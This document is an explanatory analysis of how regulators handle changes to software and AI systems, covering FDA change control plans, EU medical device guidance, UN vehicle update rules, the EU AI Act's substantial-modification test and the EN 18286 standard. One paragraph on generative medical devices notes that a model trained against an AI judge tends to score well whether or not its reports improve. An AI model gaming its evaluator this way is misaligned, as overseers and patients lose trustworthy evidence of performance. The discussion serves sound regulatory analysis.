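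The main argument for plans is that delay also harms patients, because hospitals keep using the worse version while a regulator reviews the better one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could become bottlenecks that keep improvements from patients.

Plans also make it harder for a manufacturer to cheat by retraining its software and then picking whichever measure looks best. The manufacturer commits to the test data, the measure and the limit before anyone knows the result, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. In this respect, a plan can be stricter than a change procedure under ISO/IEC 42001, where the company may revise its own criteria.

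The main objection to these plans is that the regulator approves a method without seeing the results. The manufacturer gathers the images, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. If it later applies for another change, it has to summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Manufacturers also run the tests for an original application, but the FDA reads those results before the product goes on sale. Under a plan, the FDA relies instead on records, inspections and the threat of penalties.

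A plan can also go out of date. Manufacturers choose its limits based on the patients, equipment and medical practice they know about, and a test that was sensible in 2025 may miss a problem that appears in 2028. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, which helps if someone notices that the patients have changed. Plans can also allow too many combinations of changes to test. A plan with ten optional changes allows 1,024 versions of the product, and no manufacturer will test them all, which supports the FDA's advice to keep the list short.

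The case for advance approval is strongest when the same kind of change recurs, such as supporting another X-ray machine, and the test measures what matters to patients. It is weaker when a change could cause harm that the test was not designed to find. Learning how often that happens would require comparing the faults that emerge after planned updates with those that emerge after separately reviewed ones, because the number of devices with plans doesn't show it.

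Other countries may adopt the method in the meantime. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how they could do so, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Europe's guidance on significant software changes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no counterpart to section 515C, although the EU AI Act makes some allowance for changes that a provider determines in advance. RAPS's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under the general European rule, the manufacturer decides whether a new release changes the device significantly and, if it does, carries out a new conformity assessment before selling that release.

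The best-known list of significant software changes is in MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together experts from the EU's national authorities. The group published it in March 2020 and revised it in 2023. The 2017 regulation replaced older directives but lets devices certified under them stay on sale for a transitional period, provided that their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. MDCG 2020-3 has the narrow legal purpose of helping manufacturers of these older devices work out which changes would end that permission.

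The first edition sorted software changes by kind:

| Significant | Not significant |
| --- | --- |
| A change to an algorithm | A fix for an error that poses no safety risk |
| A new or substantially changed operating system | A security update |
| An algorithm that takes over an input the user used to provide | A new language or screen layout that does not affect performance |
| A new diagnostic or therapeutic feature | An improvement in operating efficiency |

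Suppose the patient has to enter each dose on an older insulin pump. An update that lets the software choose and deliver the dose by itself is a significant change, so the pump needs certification under the new regulation. The pump can stay on sale under its old certificate if the update only translates the menus into Polish.

Retraining the feeding tube classifier changes its algorithm, so on a plain reading of the European list the change is significant, even if the new version is better on every test. In the United States, a manufacturer with a plan could release the same version as soon as it passed its tests. The European list is easier to apply, because a manufacturer can use it before running any tests. But it treats a slight retraining much like a complete redesign, and gives manufacturers of older devices a reason not to update their models.

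The RAPS chapter describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the manufacturer sets boundaries and a protocol for later changes. In one example, a hospital that uses AI to predict sepsis begins recording two more blood measurements. The manufacturer has already shown that the software can use them, so the hospital may retrain its local model by following the protocol.

The chapter's other example is software that reads the curves produced by PCR tests on plant, animal and human samples. A second company trains it further on one test for the virus that causes COVID-19, until it becomes especially good at reading that test. The new claim is narrower, but it is still a significant change because buyers will expect a specialised product to perform better. The second company takes on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities. As with the FDA's intensive care monitor, an improvement can require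 a new assessment if it changes what the manufacturer claims.

### UN Regulation No. 156: software updates for vehicles

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, use type approval for vehicles. An authority approves a type of car against technical regulations, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of cars that match it. But a car may receive different software over the air after it leaves the factory. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers these updates. It does not apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

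The regulation first requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying the software in each vehicle, finding out which other systems an update could affect, checking that the update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it, and keeping records. An approval authority or its technical service assesses the system and, if it passes, the manufacturer gets a certificate that lasts up to three years. The certificate resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it is compulsory because the manufacturer needs it to get a vehicle type approved under the regulation.

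The second requirement links software to type approval with an identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software relevant to Regulation No. 79, on steering, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each number, and an inspector can use the number to check whether a car's software matches its approval. Unlike an ordinary version number, the RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars can therefore have the same RXSWIN and run slightly different code, if the difference doesn't affect the approval.

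Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects an approved system, or adds or alters functions that were not there at the time of approval. Suppose a carmaker plans three updates:

- New colours for the entertainment screen affect no approved system. The carmaker records that conclusion and releases the update.
- An adjustment to lane keeping makes the car steer more firmly in bends. This affects the approved steering system, so the carmaker notifies the approval authority. Regulation No. 79 limits the sideways acceleration that such a function may cause in a passenger car to 3 metres per second squared. The authority can accept documents showing that the car stays below the limit, or ask for further tests. If it extends the approval, the software gets a new R79SWIN.
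- A function that changes lanes automatically was not part of the original approval. The carmaker needs the authority to approve it against the requirements for that function before releasing it.

The vehicle approval authority checks that the manufacturer has a sound way of identifying which updates affect the approval, and then deals with those updates. Unlike the FDA, it does not agree to future updates in advance. The weak point is that the manufacturer can misjudge an update. If it wrongly concludes that an update has no effect on steering, the authority may not hear about the update until something goes wrong.

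This method can work for software with no single measure of success, since a company can record any update and ask which functions it affects. But it depends on separating the functions, which is feasible when one program controls the steering and another the brakes. If a single trained network turns camera images into both steering and braking commands, any retraining could affect both, and the manufacturer can't rule out an effect by checking which file changed. The authority could still measure sideways acceleration, but no single measurement can establish whether the car will recognise a cyclist in fog.

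### Medical devices built on generative models

The FDA's plans depend more heavily on the task being narrow. In the feeding tube example, radiologists can establish the right answer for each image, and there are two kinds of error. Generative models, which produce text or images, are harder to fit into this scheme. According to MedTech Dive, their outputs vary, which makes it difficult to evaluate them and to ensure that their performance does not worsen over time.

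The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee for advice on the problem. The committee first met in 2024 to discuss generative AI devices over their whole life cycle, MedTech Dive reports. It did not vote on recommendations, but its members grouped their advice under evaluation before sale, risk management, and monitoring after sale.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative devices that contains 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper is not guidance. It also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. One idea is to assess a device's competence in a way loosely inspired by how clinicians qualify. The law firm Katten (2026) describes this as benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, with expectations that depend on the device's clinical significance and autonomy.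 The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents change plans as the way forward for medical agents that keep changing after deployment, calling them the "regulatory hinge". This seems optimistic. Under the current guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a manufacturer would have trouble listing these for an agent that works out for itself what to change next.

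This kind of test is harder to apply to even a modest generative product. Suppose a model writes full reports on chest X-rays, and the manufacturer sets a limit for each of 50 findings, using the same test as for feeding tubes. An update with a true sensitivity of 92 per cent for every finding would have about a 94 per cent chance of passing each test, but only about a 4 per cent chance of passing all 50 if the results are independent. The manufacturer would therefore nearly always have to hold back an update that was just as good as the original. It could use looser limits or far more images, but it would still have no test for a report that mentions every finding but words one of them misleadingly.

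A manufacturer might use another language model to grade the reports. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The 2026 discussion paper extends the FDA's expectation of independence to these judges and suggests rerunning the benchmarks after a device changes, but does not specify what evidence is enough when a judge has selected the change. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected this way and made under a plan. This would bring back some of the delay that plans were meant to avoid, but it is a sensible precaution because a model trained to score well with a judge will tend to do so whether or not its reports have improved.

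Plans also assume that the manufacturer controls the change, but many generative products run on another company's general-purpose model. Katten reports that manufacturers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. The FDA has raised the possibility of a master file on such a model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

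## The EU AI Act's test for a substantial modification

The EU AI Act uses a single test to determine when a change to a system that has passed its conformity assessment means it needs another one. The same test applies to credit-scoring software, exam-marking software and face recognition, whereas medical and vehicle regulators can write rules for one kind of product.

The test for a substantial modification matters only for high-risk AI systems. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I and that an outside body has to assess. Or its intended purpose can be listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.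 High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The energy company's refund assistant belongs to neither group, so the company could edit the prompt 500 times a year without needing a conformity assessment. If the company used the assistant to judge which customers are creditworthy, the assistant would fall under Annex III and the test would apply.

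### The definition, step by step

The definition appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the Act. Point 23 works as a series of questions:

1. Has the system changed since it went on the market or into service? If only its users or surroundings have changed, there is no substantial modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
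3. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements? If it does, it is a substantial modification.
4. If compliance is unaffected, does the change modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed? If it does, it is also a substantial modification.

Suppose a provider sells banks software that estimates whether applicants for personal loans will repay. An unplanned update to the screen colours passes all four questions and needs no new assessment. One that adds applicants' shopping records to the training data probably fails the third question, because the provider's original reasons for thinking the data suitable and the results fair did not cover those records.

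The fourth question depends on documents as well as code, because the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore give unchanged software a new purpose by publishing a brochure that recommends it for pricing life insurance. Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification would not cover this, because a brochure is not "a change to an AI system". The provider would gain little, though, since its assessment covered loans and it would have no evidence that the software is fit for insurance.

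It is harder to say how much a purpose must change for the modification to be substantial. Schnurr thinks a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds the answer less clear when a provider expands a purpose within one listed use. Expanding from personal loans to mortgages would be an example. Both involve credit scoring, but wrongly refusing a mortgage can prevent a family from buying a house.

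### When a change "affects" compliance

The Act words the third question in two ways. In Article 3, a change counts if compliance "is affected". In *Recital 128*, from the Commission's edition, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough to make the product "a new AI system". The recital's examples are changes of operating system and software architecture. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.

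The difference determines whether the provider can test a change before it needs a new assessment. If the loan software moves to a new operating system, the provider needs a new assessment straight away under the recital, because the move might have an effect. Under the article, it can rerun its tests first and continue without a new assessment if they show that nothing has changed.

Annex VII, which sets out the procedure for assessment by a notified body (an outside assessor that the authorities have designated), comes close to reconciling the two. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change calls for a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Most Annex III providers have no notified body, so they have to judge for themselves both whether a change could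 have such an effect and whether it is serious enough to require a new assessment.

"Affected" is vague too. The most workable reading is that a change affects compliance if the reasons the provider gave in its original assessment may no longer hold. Schnurr suggests something similar when he proposes that the Commission look for "significant" effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. On a narrower reading, compliance is affected only if the system no longer meets the requirements, but then the new assessment would be pointless, because nobody may sell a non-compliant high-risk system anyway. On a broader reading, it is affected if any measure of performance has moved, and almost every retraining would count, including one that only improved the system.

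The definition also has no rule for small changes that add up. A provider that compares each version only with the one before may never find a substantial modification. A careful provider would also compare each version with the last assessed one, much as the FDA asks manufacturers to compare changes with the original device.

### Systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that adjust themselves while people use them. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point.

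Suppose the loan software retrains itself every night on the latest repayment records. In its documentation, the provider has committed to keeping overall accuracy at 80 per cent or higher and the difference in accuracy between men and women at 3 percentage points or lower. After six months the figures are 84 per cent and 2 points, so the software is within both limits. Three months later they are 85 per cent and 5 points. Overall accuracy has improved, but the provider never assessed a difference that large. The provider can go back to an earlier version or carry out a new conformity assessment.

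The provider could have allowed a difference of 10 points from the start, but it would then have had to show that a system with that difference still meets the requirements. Schnurr therefore describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the beginning but avoids reassessments later, including those that would otherwise fall on customers who adjust the product.

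This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while an Annex III provider that assesses itself approves its own limits on later changes.

The exception does not clearly cover the more common case, in which engineers retrain a model and release the new version themselves. Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But under the second question in the definition, a provider can still avoid a substantial modification by planning monthly retraining in the initial assessment. The Act sets no minimum here for what a provider must specify about a planned change. A provider that only predicted it would retrain at some point, without stating any limits, would have a weak case. The European quality standard EN 18286 covers planned changes in more detail.

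Even a planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for the elderly. Some patients now get a different risk class. The ward system was tested on the old classes, so it may raise alarms too readily or not readily enough, although nobody has changed it.

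On a literal reading, none of the hospital's systems has had a substantial modification. Neither has a loan model that gets worse because of a recession, since the first question requires the system itself to have changed. The Act leaves these cases to the provider's risk management and to post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects experience from the system's use and checks whether it still complies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission considers that the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications "in principle", but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

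### Who carries out the new assessment

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment even if the same customer keeps using it. However, Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guidance on product law lets manufacturers keep the tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. If the loan company replaces its model, it has to test accuracy again, but it can keep its evidence on event logs if logging works as before.

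For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body, under a procedure called internal control. For the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Products under Annex I follow the procedures in their own safety laws.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or are opaque. They say an assessor has to examine the organisation as well as the product, and return while the system is in use. Internal control requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality management system. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits outside assessors and so has an interest in the matter.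 Their argument is still sound, because if a provider wrongly decides that a change is not substantial, nobody else may review that decision until an authority investigates.

Lawmakers have since dealt with part of the complaint. The original Act did not always require an assessment of the quality management system for AI in products under Annex I. The Commission proposed adding this assessment but dropping the Act's own rules on examining technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass without anyone assessing the AI system itself. The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the documentation rules and adds both assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality management system. It makes no such change for the seven areas under internal control.

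### When a customer becomes the provider

The company that modifies a system may not be the one that built it. Under *Article 25* of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

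If a bank adds shopping records to the loan software on its own initiative, and this counts as a substantial modification, the bank becomes the provider and has to do the new conformity assessment. The software company is no longer the provider of the bank's version, though it still is for its other customers.

The bank may find the assessment difficult because it did not train the original model. Article 25 therefore obliges the first provider to cooperate, which under the 2026 amendment includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception makes sense for a general-purpose assistant but hardly for loan software, which was already high-risk. The amendment also applies the Act's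 fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover to a failure to cooperate.

The third situation could turn many customers into providers. Schnurr gives the example of university staff who use a general-purpose assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. It is unclear whether the assistant has acquired a high-risk purpose. If the threshold is low, thousands of schools and employers could have to carry out conformity assessments for tools they thought of as ordinary office software. The purpose can be even harder to identify with agents, which choose their own steps.

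Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would shift some of this burden back to suppliers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a supplier that presents its product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses would be treated as intending those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The supplier would already be the provider of a high-risk system, so a customer who used it for credit scoring would not be changing its purpose.

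It is also unclear what happens when the supplier of a general-purpose model replaces the model inside another company's high-risk product. The replacement may well be a substantial modification if the product's provider did not plan for it. Article 25 requires the two companies to have a written agreement on information, technical access and other assistance. It doesn't mention advance notice of a new model, so a prudent provider would put that in the contract. The model itself comes under a separate rule for general-purpose models.

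### Where the test comes from

The idea is older than the AI Act. The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains how EU product laws work, has long treated a heavily altered product as a new one. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) reports that the 2022 edition turned this into a three-part test. A modified product is new if all three conditions hold:

1. Somebody has changed its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
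2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody supplies the modified product on the market, or puts it into service where the law covers that.

Whoever made the modification then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking, as CMS's *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules* explains. Maintenance does not count as a substantial modification. If a repairer fits a spare part that performs better because technology has improved, the product is not new, as long as it stays within the use and performance range of the original design. Schnurr adds that the Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance when they do not affect compliance.

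The AI Act has no direct equivalent of the Blue Guide's second condition, which is about risk. An update that makes loan software better for everyone and creates no new hazard would not produce a new product under the Blue Guide, but under the Act the provider has to argue that the improvement does not "affect" compliance. The Act also omits the third condition, since the duty to reassess applies whether or not the provider distributes the modified system further.

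The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, has the closest relative of the AI Act's definition. Under its Article 3(30), a change after release is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's essential security requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The tests line up as follows:

| Text | Changes planned in advance | Effect that makes a change substantial |
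| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Guide | Exempt if the first risk assessment foresaw them | A different hazard or a higher risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | No exemption in the definition | Compliance is affected, or the purpose changes |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | Exempt if the first conformity assessment foresaw or planned them | Compliance is affected, or the purpose changes |
| AI Act, Recital 128 | Exempt for systems that continue to learn | Compliance may be affected, or the purpose changes |

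The explanatory text of the Cyber Resilience Act gives more guidance on software updates (copy published by Springlex, 2024). A security update that only reduces risk, usually through small changes to the code, is generally not a substantial modification, even if it alters how the product functions. A minor update, such as a new language or new icons, is generally not substantial either. An update that changes the product's original functions, type or performance is substantial if it also meets the law's criteria.

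The Commission has drafted further guidance on that law, which Schnurr summarises. Under the draft, manufacturers should consider whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. The draft includes worked examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not. The law's definition does not exempt planned changes, but the draft focuses on risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, which brings it closer to the AI Act.

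Schnurr recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds, because the AI Act covers discrimination and human oversight as well as security. An exemption for fixes would also be riskier in the AI Act. Retraining a model to remove a bias against one group may change its answers for every other group, whereas a programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the code alone. Without an exemption, however, a provider that discovers a bias may face a new assessment for correcting it.

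### New dates for the high-risk rules

No provider has had to apply any of this to a high-risk system yet. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

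Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Act's prohibitions, such as those on certain kinds of social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

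The exemption's cut-off date changed late. Before the final text was published, Slaughter and May pointed out that the exemption still covered only systems launched before 2 August 2026, so a system launched in 2027 would have had no protection. The final regulation ties the exemption to "the date of application of Chapter III". That chapter has more than one such date, but the phrase most naturally means the date when the requirements start to apply to the system in question. The Commission's Frequently Asked Questions page still gives the old cut-off.

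The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If the loan company lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other banks after 2 December without a conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged.

### "Significant changes in their designs"

The wording of Article 111(2) differs from the definition of a substantial modification. Under *Recital 177*, the two ideas are equivalent in substance, but the definition is hard to apply literally to an old system. Such a system never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of what its provider foresaw or planned, and no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. It may never have met the high-risk requirements, so it is odd to ask whether a change has affected its compliance. The provider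 has to reconstruct a baseline from old specifications, test results and sales material. Any provider that hopes to use the exemption would be wise to save these before the cut-off.

The recital also refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", while the article mentions only design. Suppose a bank has used a program to score personal loans since 2025 and starts using it for mortgages in 2029, without altering the software. The program is still exempt under the article's wording, but may not be under the recital. The bank could argue that the exemption still applies because a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks, but relying on that argument would be risky.

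One criticism of the exemption is that it rewards companies for leaving old systems unchanged. If the old loan program has become less accurate because people's working lives have changed, its owner could retrain it with new data and a better method. But if this counts as a significant change, the owner must also set up risk management, write the technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. The owner can avoid these duties by leaving the program alone. Applicants then get the older model's worse decisions, and competitors with newer and safer products bear costs that the owner does not. The European guidance on older medical devices has a similar effect, because a change to an algorithm can end a device's permission to stay on sale.

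Recital 177 justifies the exemption on the grounds that companies need legal certainty and time to adapt, and that their customers need to keep using the systems they have. If the law applied to every existing system at once, a hospital or a bank might have to switch off software it depends on if the provider has gone out of business or no longer has the training records. Small repairs do not end the exemption, and data protection and discrimination law still apply to the old systems.

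This is a good argument for a transitional period, but it doesn't explain why the exemption for private companies has no end date. Public authorities have until August 2030, and lawmakers could have given banks and employers a deadline too. How much harm this does will depend on the kind of system. A product built on a hosted general-purpose model probably can't stay unchanged for long, because the supplier will eventually retire the model, but a small scoring program that runs on a company's own computers could go unchanged for decades. Nobody knows how many such programs there are, because their providers have not had to register them under the Act.

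### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among planned documents, and Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that work on them would take place during 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them, even as a draft. The May draft is a separate document about which systems are high-risk.

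Schnurr has proposed what they could contain. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he wrote it in a personal capacity. He suggests general criteria, such as whether a new function creates or increases a risk, and lists of changes that do and do not count, like those for medical devices. He also sorts changes by where they happen:

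- in the model, for example through fine-tuning or a new type of input
- in the rest of the system, such as new tools, new data sources or a revised system prompt
- in the safeguards, such as a filter or a safety threshold
- in the organisation, for example when different people become responsible for human oversight

This would make it harder for a provider to overlook a change to a prompt or filter when the model's version number stays the same. But it would only show the provider which parts of the system to check. Two edits to the same prompt can have very different effects, so an entry such as "revised system prompt" would need further conditions before it could go on either list.

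Numerical limits would be more predictable, and Schnurr supports them where they are feasible. The Commission could, for instance, treat a change as substantial if the error rate for any group of applicants rises by more than a set amount. It would have to set different limits for different uses, because a rise in errors that is acceptable for loan software might not be for a system that controls a power grid.

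## EN 18286: the European quality standard and changes planned in advance

While providers wait for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification, they can find more detailed instructions in EN 18286, a quality management standard. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. It lists the topics the quality management system must cover, including design controls, testing, suppliers and a procedure for managing modifications, but gives little detail on them. EN 18286 adds requirements that providers can follow and assessors can check.

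The Commission first requested standards for the Act in May 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out that December. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The European standards body CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, therefore wrote a new standard in a joint committee instead of adopting the existing one.

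The committee's draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, and national standards bodies had until 22 January 2026 to vote and comment. The vote on the final text closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue of iTeh Standards, a standards retailer. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the formal adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it has been applicable as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers have more than a year to implement it.

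### What the presumption of conformity covers

A provider that follows EN 18286 does not get a presumption of conformity with the whole AI Act. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement from the British standards body BSI, could suggest otherwise because it describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act".

The scope of the presumption depends on Annex ZA, a table in the standard that matches its clauses with provisions of the law. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the table covers:

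- the first sentence of Article 11(1), under which the provider must draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date
- the opening sentence of Article 17(1) and all thirteen points below it, of which point (a) includes managing modifications
- Article 72, on post-market monitoring

The table marks Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt their quality management to their size, as not covered. A small company that simplifies a procedure therefore has no presumption that the simplified version is acceptable.

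Only the table in the published standard has legal effect, and it can differ from the table in the draft. CEN-CENELEC's announcement specifically mentions Article 17. A provider that wants to rely on the presumption of conformity for Article 11 or Article 72 should check the published table and the Implementing Decision.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. According to the European Commission's standardisation request, a presumption of conformity with these articles depends on cited standards that cover them. The joint committee is writing separate standards for that purpose. If the provider of the loan software follows EN 18286, the authorities presume that it manages its work as Article 17 requires, but not that the software is accurate or fair.

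CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof in the provider's favour, but not as automatic approval. Under internal control, no outside assessor checks before release whether the provider has followed the standard.

### Quality as compliance with the law

ISO's vocabulary defines quality as the degree to which something's characteristics meet requirements, and in ISO 9001 those include customers' expectations. The draft of EN 18286 removes the words "degree of" and counts only regulatory requirements. Suppose a bank complains that its loan software takes a minute to score each applicant. That could be a quality problem under ISO 9001, but under the draft it is one only if the delay breaks a legal requirement. Software that every bank likes would still lack quality under the draft if it unlawfully discriminated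 against women. Smith notes that this meaning surprises many people who are unfamiliar with regulatory quality management.

The draft also gives the provider less choice than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation decide which of its listed controls to apply. Smith explains that a harmonised standard must not leave room for arbitrary choices, so a provider can't pick only the controls it prefers. CMS adds that the draft focuses on the conformity of each AI system rather than on the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

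The draft of EN 18286 covers changes to the quality management system in clause 10.4 and changes to AI systems in clause 9.3, so a provider is less likely to confuse them. It also uses the Act's definition of a substantial modification, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word "significant" without defining it.

The drafters changed one part of that definition. The Act's definition covers effects on compliance with its own requirements for high-risk systems, while the draft refers to all "applicable regulatory requirements", which could include data protection law. A change that affected only compliance with data protection law could be substantial under the draft but not under the Act. The Act still determines whether the provider needs a new conformity assessment, so the wider definition mainly encourages providers to be cautious.

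### How the October 2025 draft handles changes

Suppose the provider of the loan software plans to add applicants' rent payments to its training data. Meanwhile, the company that supplies credit histories starts recording missed payments differently, and the software begins to rate some reliable borrowers as risky. The provider did not intend this second change and may not know about it. Clause 9.3 requires the provider to have a process for controlling planned changes and for reviewing the consequences of unintended ones that could lead to a substantial modification. The provider must have procedures to identify, document and review modifications of either kind.

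The provider must also keep the system under "recurrent review", to make sure that risks to health, safety and fundamental rights remain acceptable and to identify any change in those risks promptly. The draft does not set an interval for these reviews. Once the provider has identified a change, it must review it and, if needed, take action to address:

- adverse effects on the system's quality
- any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment
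- gaps in monitoring and detection

The second trigger uses the last conformity assessment as the baseline for risk, so the draft covers small changes that add up, which the Act's definition does not address.

Changes that are not substantial still need testing. Under clause 8.4, the provider must validate them before release, and its test plans must include numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for judging whether the results are acceptable. If the energy company used its assistant to judge customers' creditworthiness, the clause, read plainly, would require this for each of its 500 prompt edits a year. The company would have to automate most of its tests or edit the prompt less often.

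### Version identification and supplied models

Clause 9.1.1 requires procedures for identifying each version of an AI system. The provider must be able to match each version to its instructions for use, technical documentation and test evidence, and to trace which companies received it. If a bank questions a decision from last March, the provider should be able to find the documents for the version the bank was using then.

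The draft standard does not define when a change creates a new version of an AI system. It only recommends linking the system's version to its datasets and to the versions of its components, such as the AI model. A provider whose supplier replaces the underlying model could therefore argue that its own version number need not change, which would weaken traceability when the provider needed it.

Clause 9.2 on suppliers makes that argument harder to defend. The provider must ensure and document that supplied components stay "within the control of its quality management system", and must monitor how well suppliers meet its requirements. A provider that calls a hosted model by its general name instead of a dated one would probably struggle to do this. The clause recommends telling suppliers what the provider expects of them, but it does not specifically require the provider to obtain advance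 notice of a replacement.

*prEN 18229-1* (iTeh Standards, 2026), a companion draft on logging, contains a subclause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. Logs of these events could help a provider find changes that nobody reported.

### Monitoring after release

Clause 9.4 of the draft also covers changes outside the system, such as a recession that makes the loan software less accurate. The clause requires the provider to monitor each system from release until nobody uses it, and to evaluate whether it still complies.

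The monitoring must cover the system's performance, its possible negative effects and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, the provider of the ward alarm system would therefore have to consider how the alarm system depends on the other system's risk estimates.

The provider must also define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft lists single events, several events within a set period, shifts in performance over time, and tolerances for acceptable deviation. For the loan software, a breach could be one refusal caused by a fault, twenty complaints in a month, a steady fall in accuracy over a quarter, or accuracy below 80 per cent. Shifts in performance over time include drift, which an organisation can easily miss if it looks only at individual failures.

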